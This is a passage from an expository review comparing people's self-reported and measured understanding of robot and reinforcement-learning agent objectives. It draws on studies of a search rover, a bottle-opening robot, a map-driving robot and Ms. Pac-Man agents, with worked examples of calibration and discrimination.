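# Self-reported versus measured understanding of robot and agent objectives

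## Two ways to measure whether someone understands a robot's objective

A robot's objective is what its designers built or trained it to achieve. People who supervise a robot, work beside it or look for its faults need some idea of that objective, and researchers in explainable AI try to convey it with text, pictures, video clips and other explanations. To find out whether an explanation worked, researchers can ask people how well they understand the robot, which gives self-reported understanding. They can also ask questions about the robot that have known right answers and score the responses, which gives measured understanding.

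Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have tested few explanations of these agents on people. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey of 74 papers in which only 16 included a user study. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write that the studies that do involve people tend to rely on self-report. They object that such ratings show what users think of an explanation, not what it enables them to do. How much this objection matters depends on how closely ratings correlate with measured understanding.

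### An objective as a weighted sum

Take a robot that carries parcels through an office building. Its designers want it to be fast, and they want it to keep its distance from people, and the two aims conflict whenever the quickest way is a busy corridor. They can write the compromise as a reward function, a rule that gives each moment of a trip a score, and have the robot seek the highest total. Suppose it loses one point for every second that passes and *w* points each time it comes within a metre of someone. For a whole trip:

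total reward = −1 × (seconds taken) − *w* × (people passed within a metre)

This objective has two features, seconds and close passes, with weights −1 and −*w*. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) propose ways to test people's understanding only for objectives of this form.

Let *w* be 20. The corridor takes 40 seconds and has three people in it, so the direct route scores −40 − 60 = −100. The detour takes 70 seconds and has nobody on it, so it scores −70 and the robot takes it. On the next trip, the corridor has only one person in it. The direct route now scores −60, which is higher than the detour's −70, so the robot drives past the person.

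Someone who watched only the first trip could easily conclude that the robot keeps away from people. If asked, they might sincerely say they understood the robot, then wrongly predict a detour on the second trip. The first trip shows only that *w* is more than 10, and the second adds that it is less than 30.

This observer has formed what psychologists call a mental model, which is a person's beliefs about what the robot is trying to do and how it chooses its actions. Researchers can't inspect a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say and do. But people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, as Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) note in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They also hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations help users build a good mental model, which then leads to appropriate trust and better performance. A lot of later work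 takes this hypothesis for granted. If satisfying explanations reliably led to good mental models, researchers could use satisfaction ratings in place of a test of understanding.

Experimenters have tried many kinds of explanation. For the parcel robot, the main ones would look like this:

- A demonstration shows the robot making one or more complete trips, usually good ones, sometimes a deliberately bad one for contrast.
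- A behaviour summary is a short set of clips from situations in which the choice of action matters most, such as the entrance to a crowded corridor.
- A saliency map is a picture of the scene that highlights whatever most influenced the robot's choice, perhaps the three people.
- Reward bars split the expected score of each action into its parts: −40 for time and −60 for people on the direct route, −70 and 0 on the way round.
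- A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led the robot to act otherwise. With one person in the corridor instead of three, it would have gone straight on.
- Plain text puts the reason or the objective into words, for instance that avoiding one close pass is worth twenty seconds.

A user who reads the features and weights still has to work out what the robot will do, and Sanneman and Shah warn that people may grasp every weight and yet fail to turn that knowledge into a plan. A user who watches clips has to infer the weights from the robot's behaviour. How well people do after an explanation therefore depends partly on whether the experimenter tests their knowledge of the weights or their ability to predict behaviour.

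### Asking people

The simplest measure is a single question answered with yes or no or on a short scale. A typical one is "Is the robot predictable?" Towers and colleagues asked several five-point questions in a study where participants had to work out a game-playing agent's goal. Participants rated their confidence after each answer, from "Very Unconfident" to "Very Confident". After each kind of explanation, they also rated how easy it had been to identify the goal and answered "How well did the explanation help you understand the agent's goal?", from "Did Not Understand At All" to "Completely Understood".

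Longer questionnaires use several statements, so one oddly worded item affects the result less. The best known in this field is probably the Explanation Satisfaction Scale of Hoffman and colleagues, which has eight statements, each rated on five levels of agreement. One reads "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail". Others cover whether the explanation is satisfying, seems complete, is useful to the person's goals, and lets them judge when to trust the system. The scale measures a feeling, since its designers define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system.

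To validate the satisfaction scale, they had 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers judge whether each statement was essential to measuring satisfaction. The statements had good internal consistency (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect consistency). Eight volunteers then rated good explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control, and bad ones that were sparse and partly wrong. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but, with eight raters, not statistically significant by the usual threshold. Neither step compared the ratings with a test of what the raters had learned, so the validation doesn't show whether a high score reflects understanding.

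For robots there is a more recent and much larger instrument. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, wrote 64 statements, tried them on 322 people and kept 26, with seven grades of agreement each. They named the result the Transparency Of RObots Scale, or TOROS. The statements form three groups:

| Group | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Illegibility | "I am confused about the robot's general objectives." |
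| Explainability | "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions." |
| Predictability | "I feel confident in predicting the robot's next moves." |

Another 901 people, taking part in English, German or Italian, then watched a video of a robot that behaved either transparently or opaquely. Average ratings for the two videos differed by about two standard deviations, so the scale clearly distinguishes a robot that signals what it is doing from one that does not.

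The questionnaire measures perceived transparency, which Angelopoulos and colleagues insist on distinguishing from the robot's actual properties because of the results of the first of their two experiments. Each of the 322 participants saw one of eight picture stories about a robot on its way to a charging station. The experimenters separately varied how well the robot explained itself, how legible its behaviour was and how predictable it was. Each change affected all three groups of ratings. Better explanations even had a larger effect on the predictability ratings than more predictable behaviour did, accounting for about 12% of the otherwise unexplained variation, compared with 7%. This ranking may only reflect how strongly the pictures brought out each property. But the experiment does show that a robot's explanations can make people feel more able to predict its actions, although participants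 never had to predict any.

The timing of ratings can also distort them. People tend to find an ordinary event predictable once it has happened, and participants usually rate a robot after they have seen the outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues expected this hindsight effect to raise predictability ratings close to the maximum in their video experiment. It did not, though they think the effect needs more study.

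### Testing people

Testing whether someone understands an agent's objective requires correct answers to compare theirs against. If the agent's designers trained it on a known reward function, experimenters have those answers because they know what the agent learned to maximise and can run it to see what it does.

In a prediction task, people say what the agent will do next, or what it would do in a new situation. These tasks are easy to set up and mark, but Gyevnar and Towers point out that the answer can be easy to guess, and that a single action out of the hundreds or thousands in a run may reveal little about what the agent is working towards. In a related task, people pick the change in the scene that would make the agent act differently. Neither task is much use if the explanation already contains the answer. For example, if a counterfactual explanation includes the case of one person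 in the corridor, a question about that case is no longer a good test of understanding.

Goal identification works on the longer scale. Experimenters train several agents in the same environment on different reward functions, describe the objectives in words, and have people choose which one a given agent is pursuing. For the parcel robot, the options might be "deliver as fast as possible", "stay away from people at any cost", "balance speed against distance from people" and "use as little battery as possible". The test is easy to mark, but it requires a separately trained agent for each objective.

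Other tests measure whether people know the content of the objective. Sanneman and Shah propose four, with a scoring formula for each. In two of them, people name the features in the robot's objective and rank their importance. They do this in their own words in one test, and from a list that includes false candidates in the other. In the third test they choose the best of several routes, and in the fourth they produce the best route themselves.

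These tests can disagree. A person may correctly say that the parcel robot cares more about one close pass than about one second, but still mispredict what it does in the corridor with one person in it, because the prediction depends on how much more it cares. Someone else may have learned the pattern of detours without being able to name any of the weights. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study of each kind. In one, good diagrams of a system were not associated with good predictions, and in the other, people controlled a simulated industrial process well while understanding it poorly. They therefore recommend using more than one method. Measuring a person's understanding is harder while the robot is still learning from that person, and *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) treats it as an open problem. For example, nobody yet knows whether a person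 whose gaze follows the robot's goal understands what the robot has learned.

A test score also has to be compared with the chance level, the score that guessing would produce, which is 25% with four equally likely options and 50% with two. A score of 50% is therefore respectable on a four-option test but no better than chance on a two-option test. Guessing can beat these levels when one answer is correct more often than the others. If the parcel robot takes the direct route in eight of ten test situations, a person who always answers "direct" gets 80% without having learned how people or seconds figure in the robot's objective. Luck can also raise scores on a short test. About one in thirteen people who guess on ten four-option questions will get five or more right.

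Scoring above chance does not show that the explanation helped, because people already know about corridors and politeness, and they also learn from watching the robot. A control group should see the same behaviour and answer the same questions without the explanation. The difference between the groups' scores then shows how much the explanation contributed. Ratings need a control group even more than scores do because they have no chance level. An average of 3.5 out of 5 for "understanding" can't be interpreted without another group's average for comparison.

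### Conditions, people and single answers

"Do ratings track understanding?" can mean three different things, and a study that answers one of them may leave the others open.

Researchers may compare conditions, to see whether the explanation with the higher average rating also produces the higher average score. They may compare people, to see whether those who rate their own understanding higher get more questions right. Or they may compare one person's answers, to see whether the ones that person felt sure of are right more often than the rest.

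A made-up example shows how self-ratings can track measured understanding between groups but not between individuals. Ana and Ben get no explanation. They rate their understanding 2 and 3 out of 5 and answer six and four questions out of ten correctly. Carla and Dev read an explanation, rate their understanding 4 and 5, and get eight and six right. With the explanation, the average rating is higher (4.5 rather than 2.5), and so is the average score (seven rather than five). Within each pair, though, the person with the higher rating did worse. Across all four people, ratings and scores have a weak positive correlation of about 0.3, but it comes entirely from the difference between the groups, so it isn't evidence that people can judge their own understanding. We also can't tell from these numbers whether Dev's six right answers were the ones he felt sure of.

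Which comparison matters depends on the use. A designer choosing between two explanations needs to compare conditions. An employer who picks operators by how well they say they understand the robot relies on a comparison between people, and an operator who double-checks only the doubtful cases relies on a comparison between answers.

Ratings are hard to compare between people because some people rate nearly everything highly and others avoid the top of the scale. In *How to measure metacognition*, a review of methods for studying how well people judge their own performance, Fleming and Lau (2014) explain that one overall rating cannot separate these habits from how much insight a person has. Someone who rates their understanding too highly may not notice their mistakes, or may just dislike giving low ratings. Researchers need a confidence rating for each answer to separate the two, and Hoffman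 and colleagues likewise advise collecting one for every prediction.

### Calibration and discrimination

If people state their confidence in each answer, researchers can measure calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A well-calibrated person is right on 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones, regardless of how confident they are overall.

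Suppose someone answers ten questions about the parcel robot. They give five answers with 90% confidence and get four right (80%). They give the other five with 60% confidence and get two right (40%). Their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 10 points in the first group and 20 in the second, so they are overconfident by an average of 15 points.

For discrimination, pair every right answer with every wrong one. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. In 12 of them the right answer had the higher confidence, in 2 the wrong one did, and 10 are ties. With ties counting half:

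discrimination = (12 + 10/2) / 24 = 17/24 ≈ 0.71

This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Steyvers and Peters (2025) explain the measure the same way in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. A value of 1 means that every right answer was given with more confidence than any wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help predict which answers are right, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to be given with more confidence than right ones.

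Now keep the ten answers and change only the confidence:

| Confidence stated | Right answers | Average gap | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 4 of 5, 2 of 5 | 15 points | 0.71 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 4 of 5, 2 of 5 | 0 points | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0 points | 0.5 |

Lowering the numbers in the second row corrects the calibration but does not change the discrimination, because the answers stay in the same order. The person in the last row is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. The last row also shows why ties count as half. All 24 of its pairs are ties, so without the half credit the value would be 0, which would wrongly suggest that confidence was misleading rather than uninformative.

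Discrimination tends to rise as the task gets easier, which limits its use on hard tests. When people are purely guessing, their right answers are luck, and self-knowledge can't help them tell which ones are right. Fleming and Lau make this point about simple perceptual choices, but it applies here too. If an explanation leaves people at chance level, we should expect discrimination near 0.5, and that result isn't separate evidence that they lack insight.

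Most experiments on robots and agents record confidence on a five-point scale of words or bare numbers, which affects the two properties differently. Fleming and Lau point out that a confidence rating of "4" means little outside the experiment, while a stated probability of 0.7 can be checked against how often the person is right. Suppose answers marked "Confident" on a four-option test are right 55% of the time. The people who chose that label were overconfident if they took it to mean 80%, but not if they took it to mean "a good deal better than a guess". A researcher can convert the five labels into percentages, but the participants never agreed to the conversion, and the size of the calibration error depends on it. Only extreme cases avoid this problem. If answers marked "Very Confident" are right no more often than guesses, they are poorly calibrated on almost any reading of the words.

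Discrimination depends only on the order of the labels, such as "Confident" ranking above "Neutral", so any relabelling that keeps the order gives the same value. This holds within one person's answers, but when researchers pool answers from many participants, one person's 3 may be another's 5. The pooled value then mixes differences in how people use the scale with differences in what they know.

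## Physical robots that display what drives their behaviour

Bystanders can't tell a robot's objective from its casing, but its designers can display which part of its program is in control at each moment. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, did this with a small rover. They asked people new to the robot whether they understood its objective, and had them describe in their own words what it was doing and why.

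### A rover with six drives

The rover, R5, is a cheap tracked robot with a moving head that scans for obstacles and body heat. Its job is to search a space for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapse. Unlike the parcel robot, it doesn't maximise a score. It switches between six drives, each of which has a priority and a condition that triggers it. From highest priority to lowest:

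1. Sleep shuts the rover down for a fixed time to save its battery. The priority of this drive starts very low and climbs until the rover has slept. The rover only sleeps near an obstacle, because in the middle of a room it could trip someone up.
2. Protect Motors stops the rover and signals for help when the motors strain, for instance because it has jammed.
3. Moving So Look keeps the head scanning whenever the rover moves.
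4. Detect Human makes the rover move about and flash coloured lights when it is close to something warm that could be a person.
5. Emergency Avoid backs the rover away from a nearby obstacle and turns it.
6. Roam drives it around the space and steers it past obstacles.

A drive can interrupt any drive with a lower priority. If the roaming rover comes near a seated person, for example, the person's heat triggers Detect Human, which interrupts Roam. The rover stops, then flashes its lights to get the person to move, since movement in front of the heat sensor keeps triggering it and so confirms the detection. Roam then takes over again, and Detect Human stays off until the rover has travelled some distance.

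Half of the observers also saw a diagram of the robot's plan, in which each drive lit up while it was active. They could read the names of the drives, but nobody explained the diagram to them.

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the rover in a pen with various objects and a researcher. The experimenters matched the two groups for gender and number of programmers. The second experiment took place at a science museum in Bristol, where 55 adult visitors watched the real rover for at least three minutes. A monitor beside the pen showed the diagram at some times of day and stayed off at others, so a visitor's group depended on when they came.

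Everyone then filled in the same questionnaire. They answered yes or no to whether they understood the robot's objective, and answered four open questions about what its task was, why it stopped every so often, why its lights flashed and what the person in the pen was doing. One researcher, who didn't know which group the answers came from, scored each open answer 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy. In the results, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the display had no effect.

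| Study and measure | Without display | With display | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video: share who said they understood | 0.68 (15 of 22) | 0.74 (17 of 23) | 0.673 |
| Video: average score out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 0.0065 |
| Museum: share who said they understood | 0.50 (14 of 28) | 0.89 (24 of 27) | 0.0011 |
| Museum: average score out of 6 | 1.89 | 3.52 | 0.0013 |

### What the observers claimed and what they knew

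About two thirds of the people who watched the plain video (15 of 22) said they understood the rover's objective, but the group's average score was below a third of the maximum. Low scores among the seven who said no can't fully account for this. The group scored about 41 points in total, so even if those seven scored zero, the 15 who said yes averaged at most about 2.7 out of 6.

That still doesn't prove they were wrong about the objective. The yes-or-no question concerned only what the robot was trying to do, whereas the score also covered the lights and the person in the pen. A viewer who realised only that the rover was looking for people could truthfully say yes and would score 2. Fifteen such viewers would account for 30 of the 41 points. Marks for the task question alone would show whether the viewers were right about the objective, but Wortham and colleagues report only totals.

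The written answers show how badly people could misjudge what the rover was doing. One participant thought it was "Trying to create a 3d map of the area?" and had wondered whether it would throw something into a bucket. Another suggested "maybe finding certain colours", and a third decided that it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. All three had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Mapping is a sensible guess about a machine that swivels its head as it drives around a room, and Wortham and colleagues think that people without an accurate model build a plausible story from the surroundings and what they already know about robots. Such a story can make people feel that they understand the robot.

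Many people who saw the display still had a poor idea of what the rover was doing. In the video, the Sleep drive lit up every time the rover stood motionless with its lights off, yet only one viewer in the display group gave sleep as the reason for its stops. This was partly because most people thought the question about stops referred to the brief pauses in which the rover scans its surroundings.

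The display raised scores by about the same amount in both settings, but it clearly raised self-reported understanding only in the museum. With self-reports alone, the experimenters would have concluded from the video study that the display did almost nothing, while the museum study would have pointed them to the right conclusion.

It is less clear whether the setting made the difference. With the display, the share of people claiming to understand rose by 6 percentage points on video and by 39 in the museum. The groups were small, so the 33-point gap between these effects has a standard error of about 18 points and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Much of the gap also comes from the people who had no display, of whom 68% claimed understanding on video and 50% in the museum. Wortham and colleagues suggest that a robot in the same room may be more confusing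 without a display and clearer with one, but they say this needs further work. The settings also differed in other ways. The video combined three camera angles, including one from the robot, while the museum visitors answered on paper with the researchers close by, which could make people more reluctant to claim they understood.

On video, the display raised the share of people who said the rover was "thinking" from 0.36 to 0.65 (p = 0.050), but barely changed their claims of understanding. In the museum, it raised claims of understanding but had no clear effect on whether people said the rover was "thinking". Ratings of the rover's intelligence hardly changed in either setting.

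### How good the test was

Some of the improvement in scores may come from reading the labels. A viewer who sees "Detect Human" light up can mostly work out the robot's task from that label, and the museum visitors could keep watching while they wrote, presumably with the monitor still on. This doesn't make the display less useful as a tool, because people beside a working robot could read the labels too. But the questionnaire had no prediction task, so the scores don't show whether people had learned how the six drives interact.

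The marking was coarse, and only one person did it, so nobody can check whether a second marker would have given similar points. The museum scale also appears inconsistent. In the video study, the experimenters dropped the question about why the robot stops because it was ambiguous, which left three questions and a maximum of 6. For the museum, they reworded it to specify the stops "when all its lights go out" and kept it in the analysis, and six visitors answered it correctly. Four questions should give a maximum of 8, but the table of museum results still lists a range of 0 to 6. If the true maximum was 8, the museum groups scored 24% and 44%, not 32% and 59%.

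This makes it risky to compare museum scores with video scores, but it doesn't affect the comparison between museum visitors with and without the display, who answered the same questions. The maximum score may have been 6. *Using Other Minds*, Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis about this robot, gives 59% as the highest average accuracy in any of the experiments, and 3.52 out of 6 is 59%. But it is unclear how four questions worth 2 points each became a scale of 6.

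### Speech and phone screens

A screen isn't always practical, so Wortham and Rogers (2017), in *The Muttering Robot*, had the rover say aloud which behaviour it had selected. People who heard it understood the robot significantly better than people who didn't, and the improvement was similar to that from the visual display.

The voice seems to have affected self-reported understanding more than the visual display did. According to Wortham, a talking robot on video made observers much more confident in saying they understood its behaviour, whereas the visual display barely changed such reports on video. If both results hold up, two ways of conveying much the same information can improve accuracy by similar amounts but affect self-reports very differently. Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones. That concern is reasonable because the best group's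 average accuracy in the series of experiments was only 59%.

A simple bee-like cover also made observers' descriptions of the robot more accurate, perhaps because they looked at it more closely. But it drew their attention away from the robot's signals about its internal state, so those signals helped less.

In a later paper with the same main title, *Improving Robot Transparency*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) moved the diagram to a phone app. Users pointed the camera at the rover and saw its drives next to it on the screen. Among the 45 participants, those with the app rated the rover as more alive, livelier and friendlier than those without it did. In the app group, 17 of 20 people said they would trust a robot like this in their home, compared with 11 of 20 in the group without it (p = 0.038).

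Rotsidis and colleagues also conclude that the app gives people a significantly better understanding of what the robot does, but their evidence for this is much weaker. They asked people to describe what the robot was doing, but did not score the answers and printed only a random selection from each group. In these samples, some app users mentioned detecting humans and nobody from the other group did, but the wrong answer "Occasionally taking pictures" appears in both. The study therefore shows that the app made people like and trust the rover more, but not how much more they understood.

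### Trust and prediction with a bottle-opening robot

Unlike the rover study, *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) included a prediction task, using a robot that opens medicine bottles. Some bottles have safety caps that the robot must push or pinch while it twists. A viewer can see the gripper on the cap but not how hard it presses, so video alone doesn't show everything that makes an attempt succeed.

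The robot chooses its actions with two components. A planner learned from 64 human demonstrations which sequences of actions open a bottle, such as grasp, push, twist, pull. A touch model predicts the next action from the forces on the gripper. The full system weighs the touch model's predictions against the sequences the planner allows.

Edmonds and colleagues randomly assigned 150 people to five groups. Everyone watched one video of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing to open the same bottle. The first group saw only the videos. The second also saw the planner's sequence of actions unfold beside the video, and the third saw a picture of the gripper that turned from green to red as the force increased. The fourth group saw both displays. The fifth read a short written summary at the end of each video of why the robot had succeeded or failed.

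Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they believed that "this robot has the ability to open a medicine bottle". After that they watched a new attempt in stages, without any explanation, and at each stage chose the robot's next action from eight options. Guessing would give 12.5%. The supplement by Edmonds and colleagues gives these averages:

| Explanation | Trust rating (0–100) | Correct predictions |
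|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Gripper forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Planner's actions | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Planner's actions and gripper forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

On the whole, ratings and predictions agree. The two groups that saw the planner's actions had the highest scores on both measures, significantly above the group with no explanation. The picture of the gripper forces made no significant difference to either measure, and adding it to the planner's actions changed almost nothing. A designer with only the trust ratings would still have picked one of the two best explanations for prediction.

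The text summary is the exception, because its readers predicted 11 points better than people with no explanation (p = 0.036) but their trust was slightly lower. A designer who went by trust ratings would have put the text last and missed its benefit. This may be because the text explained a failure as well as a success. Learning why a robot failed may help people predict its behaviour without making them trust it more.

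The evidence for this exception isn't strong. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons on each measure, and Edmonds and colleagues report ordinary t tests for them. A strict correction for ten comparisons requires p to be below 0.005. For prediction, the two groups with the planner's actions meet that threshold (p = 0.004 and 0.002), but the text group does not. None of the differences in trust meets it.

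These results are also hard to use for comparing self-reported with measured understanding, because the trust question is about the robot's ability, not the viewer's understanding. A person could be sure that the robot can open the bottle without knowing how, or could understand why it will fail. Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, presuming that people trust a robot more when they can predict what it will do. That presumption needs testing, and the text group's results suggest that it may be wrong.

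The prediction task is also weak evidence of whether people understood the robot's objective, because everyone had just been told the objective in the trust question. They had to work out how the robot would pursue it. The live panel with the planner's actions may have had an advantage, because it showed the robot's actions in much the same terms as the answer options, and people could not learn those terms from the picture of the gripper.

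Edmonds and colleagues' main finding is that the explanations that foster the most trust need not come from the components that help the robot most. The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times. The full system succeeded significantly more often than either component alone, and the touch model was especially useful for the cap that the robot had to pinch. Yet showing people the forces that this model relies on did little to increase their trust. This finding compares trust with the robot's performance, so it isn't evidence that people's ratings diverge from their ability to predict the robot. In this study, those two mostly agreed.

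### What people do while the robot works

Another way to find out what someone thinks of a robot is to give them a different task and see how much attention they still give the robot. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, call the underlying quantity neglect tolerance, which is roughly how willing a person is to leave a robot to itself.

Sixty people played Snake, a computer game in which the player steers a growing snake and loses if it hits a wall or its own body. While they played, without being able to pause, a palm-sized robot drove across a large picture map for about a minute. They had to press a button if the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Each person did this with three maps. The robot stayed off those squares on one map, entered one early in the trip on another, and entered one late on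 the third.

Half of the participants received a brief explanation. The experimenter told them that the robot "is programmed to avoid the comets" and that they should press the button if it hit the comets anyway. The others were told only to press the button if it hit the comets. Rosenthal and Carter compared how often people pressed the game's keys and how often their snake died in the ten seconds before and after the moments when the robot could make an error. They took faster and more successful play as a sign that people trusted the robot enough to look away.

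Over the whole session, the explanation had no significant effect on the game, but its effect depended on the map, both for key presses (p = 0.045) and for deaths (p = 0.014). On the first two maps, people with the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer snakes than people without it. By the third map the difference had gone. Both groups reported the robot's errors quickly and accurately, so they weren't neglecting the robot. After each map, participants also answered a questionnaire about the robot, mostly on seven-point scales. The explanation had no overall effect on any of the answers, including how well people said they could predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that the game detected changes in trust that people did not report.

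However, the evidence for this early advantage is weak, because the two groups did not differ significantly on any single map. All participants also saw the maps in the same order, so the effect of a new robot can't be separated from the effect of a particular map or from practice at the game.

The questionnaires missed the small early effect of the explanation, but they did detect the effect of robot errors. After an error, people rated the robot as clearly less reliable and less dependable, and said they had less confidence and trust in it (p < 0.0001 for each). These results contradict Rosenthal and Carter's introduction, which says the surveys showed no differences in trust when the robot made errors.

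People who had been told that the robot was supposed to avoid the squares were more inclined to say it was malfunctioning when it entered one, while those without the explanation gave intermediate ratings (p = 0.045 for the combined effect of explanation and error). This was the right inference, because without the explanation, a robot that entered a square might have been doing what its programmers wanted. These ratings are better evidence of what people understood about the robot's objective than their play is. Someone may concentrate on the game because they trust the robot, because they know which squares to glance at, or because one clear sentence has made the supervising job easier to keep in mind.

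## Guessing an agent's goal in Ms. Pac-Man from four kinds of explanation

Towers and colleagues showed 100 people four kinds of explanation for software agents that play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. Participants chose the agent's goal from four options and rated their confidence in every choice. None of the experiments with physical robots combined these two measures, and earlier Pac-Man studies had asked people to compare agents or name the items an agent valued. Towers and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on self-reports to judge whether people can use an explanation. Their data support that conclusion, but not all of their reasons for it.

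### Four agents in one maze

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player's character runs through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. Eating one of the four energy pills turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the character can then eat them too. The experimenters trained one agent on each of four reward functions:

| Goal | Reward | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 per dot, about every two or three steps | Clear the maze and avoid ghosts |
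| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 per pill or blue ghost, about every 20 to 30 steps | Eat a pill, then hunt the ghosts |
| Survive | +0.5 for every step alive | Keep away from ghosts and use pills for protection |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for every step alive | Run into a ghost as soon as possible |

A human player might well have any of the first three goals. The fourth makes no sense in the game. The experimenters included it because people who look for faults in an agent also need to recognise irrational behaviour.

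Each question showed a still picture of the game and an explanation of what one of the agents would do there. The experimenters used every combination of 20 pictures, four agents and four kinds of explanation, which gave 320 questions. Each participant answered 16 of them, four for each kind of explanation, for a total of 1,600 answers. The participants were native English speakers from Britain and North America, recruited online, and typically took 14 minutes to complete the survey. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, and they did no better on the last question than on the first.

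Each picture appeared about equally often with each of the four agents, so the picture alone did not indicate the goal. A person who always answered "survive", or who chose whatever goal seemed to suit the picture, would average 25% correct.

### What the explanations contained

The most successful explanation was a video clip of the agent in a similar situation, with which people chose the right goal 53.0% of the time. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a doctoral thesis with more detail on the same study, describes how the method finds a clip. A computer converts each frame of the agent's recorded play into a list of 16 numbers based on the activity of the agent's neural network. It does the same for the picture in the question, finds the recorded frame with the closest list, and plays what the agent did next. The clips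 come from other moments of play, but an agent that has finished training should act in much the same way in similar situations. In an earlier survey with this method, people saw two five-second clips.

The second explanation was a forecast of the agent's rewards. Many reinforcement learning agents estimate the total future reward that each action will bring, and they give later rewards less weight. This total is a single number, so it doesn't reveal when the rewards will come. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, use the example of a drone that can take one path to four coins worth 1 point each or another to a treasure chest worth 4 points. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.95:

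coins: 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52

chest: 4 × 0.95⁴ = 3.26

The two paths have similar total rewards, although one gives a little at every step and the other gives everything at the end. The method retrains the agent's network to output the separate expected rewards instead of their total, which can still be found by adding them up. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, participants saw a bar chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, with a short summary by the language model GPT-4o. One example Towers gave the model summarizes a row of equal rewards as "The agent expects consistent positive rewards".

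In principle, such a chart is almost enough to identify the goal. Over 40 steps, the dot-eating agent should expect 13 to 20 rewards, and the agent that hunts pills and ghosts only one or two. The agent whose goal is to survive should expect a steady +0.5, and the one whose goal is to lose a life a steady −0.5 until it succeeds. But people can use these patterns only if they know how each goal is rewarded and connect that with the chart. They identified the goal correctly 34.9% of the time.

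The third explanation was a sentence that gave the agent's next action, such as moving up. Towers and colleagues included it as a baseline. To infer the goal from the action, people have to imagine playing for each goal and see which one fits. Often more than one goal fits. On nine of the 20 pictures, agents with different goals had the same best move, and on five of those nine, the dot-eating agent and the surviving agent shared it. People identified the goal correctly 28.7% of the time.

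The last was a saliency map made with a method called SARFA, which Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed to highlight only what matters for the chosen action. In a video game it works like this:

1. Take the agent's value for each possible action, which is the total reward it expects from that action. Convert the values into shares that add up to 1, by dividing the exponential of each value by the sum of all the exponentials.
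2. Blur a small part of the picture and have the agent value the actions again.
3. Calculate Δp, the amount by which the chosen action's share has fallen.
4. Calculate K, which is 1 if the agent's preferences among the other actions haven't changed and gets closer to 0 the more they have.
5. Combine the two into a score for that part of the picture: 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

Suppose an agent values moving left at 2 and moving right or up at 1 each. Left's share is e² / (e² + e + e) ≈ 0.58. If blurring a ghost lowers the value of moving left to 1, left's share falls to 0.33, the same as the other two, so Δp is about 0.24. The other two actions are still equally good, so K is 1 and the ghost's score is 2 × 0.24 / 1.24 ≈ 0.39. If blurring another object lowered all three values by the same amount, the shares would stay the same and that object's score would be 0.

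With these maps, people identified the goal 22.5% of the time. The same method had helped people solve chess puzzles. Puri and colleagues gave puzzles to 40 skilled players, who solved 57% of them without a map and 72% with a SARFA map. Two older kinds of saliency map lowered the figure to 41% and 25%. The players had to find a good move, and the SARFA map marked the pieces involved in it. In Ms. Pac-Man, the map can mark a ghost as important, but the agent's goal may be to escape from it, eat it or be caught by it. The low score is therefore evidence only against using these maps to identify goals.

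### Which goals people recognised

The thesis lists how often people chose each answer for each goal. The number of right answers, out of about 100 in every cell, was:

| Agent's goal | Clips | Reward forecast | Next action | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 41 | 31 | 25 | 27 |
| Eat pills and ghosts | 69 | 31 | 18 | 21 |
| Survive | 58 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Lose a life | 45 | 51 | 26 | 16 |

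With the clips, people mostly confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunts pills and ghosts 46 times, more often than they identified it correctly. They identified the pills-and-ghosts agent correctly 69 times, partly because they favoured that answer. They gave it 153 times and were right in 45% of those cases, compared with 60% when they chose "lose a life".

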